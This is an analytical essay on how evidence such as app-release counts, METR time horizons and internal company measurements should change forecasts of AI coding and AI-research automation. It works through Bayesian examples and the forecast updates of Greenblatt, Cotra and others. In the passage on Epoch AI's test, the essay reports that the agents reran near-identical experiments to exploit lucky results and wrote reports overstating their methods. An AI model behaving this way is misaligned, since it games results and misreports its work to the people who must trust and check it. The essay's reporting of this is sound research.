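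Tests of judgement give more direct evidence about this gap. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed its models only what had happened up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had turned out, judged the answers. It preferred the suggestion of Claude Mythos Preview, the best model tested, to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. This comparison favours the AI because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions about 20 percent of the time.

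## How these signals should change forecasts of AI capability

A flat chart of app releases fits the view that AI codes poorly, but it may fit the opposite view almost as well. It should move a forecast only as far as it is more probable under one view than under the other. Statisticians call the ratio of those two probabilities the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, multiplies it by the odds someone held beforehand:

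$$\frac{P(W\mid E)}{P(S\mid E)}=\frac{P(W)}{P(S)}\times\frac{P(E\mid W)}{P(E\mid S)}$$

Here $W$ is the hypothesis that AI is weak and can't do most of the work of writing software, $S$ is the hypothesis that AI is strong and can, and $E$ is the evidence.

Flat software release counts are evidence of weak AI only if they would be less likely under strong AI. Suppose a forecaster in September 2025 thinks weak and strong AI equally likely. If flat counts have a probability of 0.9 under weak AI and 0.1 under strong AI, the likelihood ratio is 9, and belief in weak AI rises from 50 to 90 percent. A reader convinced by Judge's charts would reason roughly like this. But if people still have to review and release everything, strong AI might often leave counts flat too. Raising the 0.1 to 0.6 cuts the ratio to 1.5, and belief in weak AI rises only to 60 percent. If useful agents are also only weeks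 old, flat counts might have a probability of 0.9 either way, and the forecaster should stay at 50 percent.

The same calculation applies to the rise in releases that followed. A forecaster who gave flat releases a probability of 0.9 under weak AI must give a rise the remaining 0.1. Under strong AI, a rise has a probability of 0.9 without bottlenecks and 0.4 with them. Starting again from even odds, the rise lifts belief in strong AI to 90 percent without bottlenecks and to 80 percent with them. Bottlenecks therefore remove most of the value of flat releases as evidence of weak AI, but much less of the value of a rise as evidence of strong AI.

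Weak AI might also cause a flood of apps, since amateurs can make mediocre ones with tools that no professional would trust. But anyone who discounts the rise in releases for this reason also has to discount the earlier flat charts. If a rise has a probability of 0.3 under weak AI and 0.4 under strong AI, seeing one increases belief in strong AI from 50 percent to only 57 percent. Flat releases then have a probability of 0.7 under weak AI and 0.6 under strong AI, so Judge's charts should have increased belief in weak AI from 50 percent to only 54 percent.

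The ratio also depends on what "weak" means. If it means only that AI can't complete a large project, a doubling of small apps is about as likely with weak AI as with strong AI, so the ratio is close to 1.

The rising counts from the App Store, crates.io, RubyGems and GitHub also aren't independent evidence, because the same influx of agents and new users probably drove them all. Four independent counts with a likelihood ratio of 4 each would have a combined ratio of 256, but the combined ratio for these four is probably much closer to 4.

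### Scoring the three readings of the flat charts

In September 2025, each explanation for the flat charts led to a different forecast for the following year. If AI was weak at coding, the counts should have stayed near their old trends, and no large program written mostly by agents should have reached production. If people were the bottleneck, the amount of code should have grown much faster than the number of finished products. If useful agents were too new, or their output too private, to show up in the counts, the counts should have risen as agents became reliable, and some of the new software should have found users.

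The weak-AI reading fit the evidence worst, since new apps doubled and Bun and the Copilot runtime both went into production. The bottleneck reading fit developers who adopted AI tools, whose code grew far more than their releases. It fit new apps less well, perhaps because a hobbyist working alone has no reviewer to wait for. The recency reading fit the timing, but early use of the new apps stayed roughly flat and companies kept buying software.

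The table shows illustrative guesses at the probabilities that a supporter of each reading would have given in September 2025. It starts with equal belief in all three readings and, for simplicity, treats them as mutually exclusive.

| Reading | New App Store apps double | Early use of new apps stays flat | Belief after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is weak | 0.05 | 0.8 | 12% |
| People are the bottleneck | 0.2 | 0.7 | 41% |
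| New software is recent or private | 0.4 | 0.4 | 47% |

The weak-AI explanation loses most of its support under almost any plausible numbers, but a small change in the numbers can reverse the order of the other two. If supporters of the recency reading had given flat use a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.4, bottlenecks would lead, 47 percent to 40. Bottlenecks and delay can also both be true, and both are compatible with strong AI.

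Anyone who fills in such a table now already knows what happened, which makes it easy to favor one side. Forecasts published at the time are a better test.

### Which signals move first

Time horizons rose long before any output count did. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024 and 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025, a 90-fold increase. The number of new iOS apps was flat for most of that period and then grew by about a quarter. A forecaster who relied only on App Store counts would have missed nearly all of the improvement.

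The signals below are in rough order of usefulness for forecasting ability, starting with those that move early and measure it directly.

| Signal | When it moved | How directly it reflects ability | What else can move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | Steadily since 2023 | Directly, on tidy tasks | Choice of tasks, errors in human times |
| Tests on projects sized in advance | Early 2026 | Directly, on a few tasks | The tester's estimates and set-up |
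| Published large builds | January to May 2026 | Directly, for one case | Choosing which results to publish |
| Commits by people using agents | Late 2025 | Fairly directly | Commit habits, who adopts |
| Share of code written by AI | Since 2024 | Partly, and less near 100 percent | Counting rules |
| Randomized trials | Between early and late 2025 | Indirectly, through speed | Withheld tasks, checking time |
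| New apps and packages | 2025, then sharply in 2026 | Indirectly | Store rules, spam, demand |
| Use, sales and investment | Little change so far | Very indirectly | Attention, marketing, habit |

A change in a signal near the bottom can still matter if almost nobody expected it. But a lack of change means little in the first year or so, because these signals are the last to respond to gains in ability. Commits among Claude Code users rose within weeks of a better model's release, whereas McKinsey's researchers don't expect to know until 2031 whether home-made tools hurt software vendors.

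Published builds are an early signal of capability, but they suffer from selection bias. Suppose 100 teams set agents to work on huge projects and publish only the successes. If each team has a 2 percent chance of success, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one succeeds. If each has a 50 percent chance, at least one success is practically certain. The likelihood ratio between these two cases is only about 1.15, so a single published success barely helps distinguish a rare fluke from a routine result. It does show that agents can complete such a project.

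Forecasters care more about the success rate, so Greenblatt's test on projects whose size he had estimated in advance is more useful to them than several famous demonstrations.

### Greenblatt and Cotra change their forecasts

Greenblatt's results led him to raise his own forecast. In an April 2026 Redwood Research post on massive easy-to-verify tasks, he put the chance of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 at just under 30 percent, up from about 15 percent. His odds rose from about 0.18 to about 0.41, so he treated the new evidence as having a combined likelihood ratio of about 2.3. That is a large change for a few months, but much less than the ratio of 9 in the first example above. He calls his guesses unstable.

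The builds were a large part of his evidence, though not all of it. Several models in a row had beaten his expectations, and he expected companies to use much more computing power for training in 2026. He had also found agents more useful than he expected when good software coordinated them.

Building a program that needs few new ideas is far from automating research, but the builds still changed Greenblatt's forecast, partly because of the shape of the trend. An agent that can notice and repair its own mistakes can keep working on a project of any length, so beyond some level of skill each doubling of the time horizon should be easier than the last. Greenblatt thinks this has already happened on easy-to-verify tasks, earlier than he expected. He predicted that by the end of 2026 the 50 percent horizon on such tasks would be years to decades, while the 90 percent horizon might still be hours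 or days.

Bun's port would have taken three engineers about a year, which was within his forecast range by May. One success can't show that agents succeed half the time, so his forecast remains largely untested.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, forecast that the best model would have a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The best measured horizon was then about five hours. At the long-run rate of slightly under two doublings a year, it would have reached a little less than 20 hours, but she forecast a higher figure because recent progress looked faster.

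Weeks later METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that her forecasts already felt much too conservative, and she guessed a horizon of more than 100 hours. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally because its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She gave more weight to the 19 software tasks in METR's set with estimated human completion times of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

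Cotra also argues that very long tasks may not be much harder than long ones. Nobody can usefully split an hour of debugging among five people, but most projects that take many months consist largely of pieces that take a few weeks. Suppose a project has ten such pieces and an agent succeeds at each one half the time. Without checking, the chance that all ten are right is about 0.1 percent. If tests catch every failure, the agent finishes after about 20 attempts on average. A horizon of a few weeks could then be enough for projects of almost any size.

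She doubts this will fully work. Splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. Carlini and Sumner both had to help their agents split up the work.

### What METR measured in November

METR's November 2026 report, by Kinniment and colleagues, gives public models a time horizon of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27 hours is close to Cotra's January median and well inside her original range, but far below her revised figure of 100 hours. Six more weeks at the reported pace would add only about eight hours.

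METR changed the tasks, so it would be hasty to conclude that her first forecast was right. In January, METR (2026) had already enlarged the old set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but 31 was still very few for measuring a model that could do most of them. In March, METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15 percent of the set, cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40 percent.

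The new tasks are harder, and some take people far longer. Cotra's second forecast was about the older kind, and she warned at the time that METR might struggle to test it. A model that scores 27 hours on the new tasks might score much higher on the older kind, if anyone had enough of those tasks to measure it.

Errors in the human task times add further uncertainty. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had timed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the timings had a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people. That would put the November figure anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time is therefore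 a better basis for forecasts than the latest horizon.

The trend has held up well. In August 2025, Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put that year's doubling time at around 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 historically. He called this somewhat faster progress but not much faster, having thought that an eight-hour horizon by then was a real possibility. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Carrying it forward 470 days to METR's November report gives

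$$2.28\times 2^{470/135}\approx 25.5\ \text{hours}$$

which is very close to 27. With the older doubling time of 210 days the result would be about 11 hours. The match is partly luck, given the change of tasks, but it means that a forecaster who simply extended the 2025 trend would have done well. Flat app releases at the time gave no good reason to expect less.

METR's 27-hour horizon and 3.6-month doubling time don't quite fit together on one scale. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and growing from one hour to 27 in 20 months takes a doubling about every 4.2 months. Harder tasks that lower the latest measurements could explain the gap, but so could fitting the trend to a different set of models.

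### From writing code to doing AI research

People are interested in coding forecasts largely because AI that could automate AI research would help build still better AI, and progress might speed up a great deal. Coding is a large part of that research, but not all of it. Epoch AI divides the work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

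Greenblatt thinks that little current research at AI companies resembles the massive tasks agents do well. Agents can write a fast version of an experiment from an exact description, build internal tools and test different prompts against a cheap benchmark. Most other research ends in an expensive test, such as a long training run, or needs judgement to choose an idea and interpret the result. He expects that excellent performance on easy-to-verify tasks alone would speed up research moderately until companies ran into some other limit.

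Epoch AI has tested the whole process directly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a better way of further training an existing model. They measured the results against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention that neither model had seen, and cut off internet access so the agents couldn't look it up.

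GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but 15 percent at equal running times because it slowed training. Fable 5's method didn't help. Both models reran nearly identical experiments to benefit from lucky results, and both wrote reports that overstated how new and useful their methods were. Someone therefore has to check all their work, which uses up part of the time that automation saves.

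The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and still fell short, so a lack of original ideas can't be the whole explanation. They also had trouble carrying out a known idea, which counts against the view that research is just coding plus good ideas.

Still, a shortfall against SDPO is weaker evidence than it looks. SDPO is a published success, and many human attempts at a new training method presumably fail. A good researcher with the same budget might not match it either. The size of the shortfall also depends on when the models were released, since Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have.

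In two case studies in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents did all the engineering on the central questions of two unpublished papers, but the papers' own authors rejected the results. METR's November tests included a similar task, in which models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's staff found none of the models' tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

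These results support the objection that judgement is improving more slowly than coding. Greenblatt suspects that AI's judgement in subjects it hasn't been heavily trained on comes mostly from pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, where he thinks progress is two to three times slower than in AI overall. At the pace of early 2026, he thought AI was at least several years from matching the best human researchers' sense of which experiments are worth the money. Anthropic's test of research decisions showed faster improvement, but it covered only moments when a person had already gone wrong.

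However, AI may not need excellent judgement to be useful. Greenblatt thinks much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, so very fast engineers with mediocre taste would speed it up considerably. People would supply the ideas, and agents might work for months on large parts of a project.

The sceptics' strongest evidence comes from real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google report for their own internal tasks. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Greenblatt had estimated that horizons were two or three times shorter on internal tasks than on METR's. Naam's extrapolations use a general index of benchmarks and a higher success rate, which may explain some of the gap between the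 two estimates. Similarly, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six leading models did Epoch's own staff work to the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Anthropic's internal measurements moved forecasters in the opposite direction. Its own models rated Claude as leading 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic didn't yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research.

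METR's November estimate that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace surprised many forecasters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI building better AI.

This evidence led to the largest change in a published forecast of any discussed here. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By then, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish member of the group had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50 percent.

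They calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under even their most aggressive model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 percent chance. The surprise could mean their model was wrong, METR's estimate is too high, or both. Outsiders can't easily judge which because METR's assessment is redacted, so they should change their forecasts less than forecasters who can see the evidence.

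The 26 percent figure by itself implies a speed-up smaller than 1.7 times. If the work that Claude leads used to take 26 percent of researchers' time and now takes none, their work as a whole goes $1/(1-0.26)\approx1.35$ times as fast. For the speed-up to reach 1.7, AI must also be speeding up the work that people still lead, as it plausibly does by writing their code.

Several people have extrapolated the rise from 1 to 26 percent. Mowshowitz quotes one extrapolation in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and is close to automating it fully by the end of that year. The date depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line through the February and August figures reaches 90 percent around the end of 2027, while an S-shaped (logistic) curve through the same points reaches it around February 2027. Both assume that the remaining work is like the work Claude already leads.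 The results with SDPO suggest that companies would have good reason to hand over the easily checked parts first. If they did, the last tasks could take much longer than either curve implies. Owen and Bye plan to repeat their test with more inventions. A model that matched an invention it had never seen would be better evidence of progress on those last tasks than another rise in the share of code.
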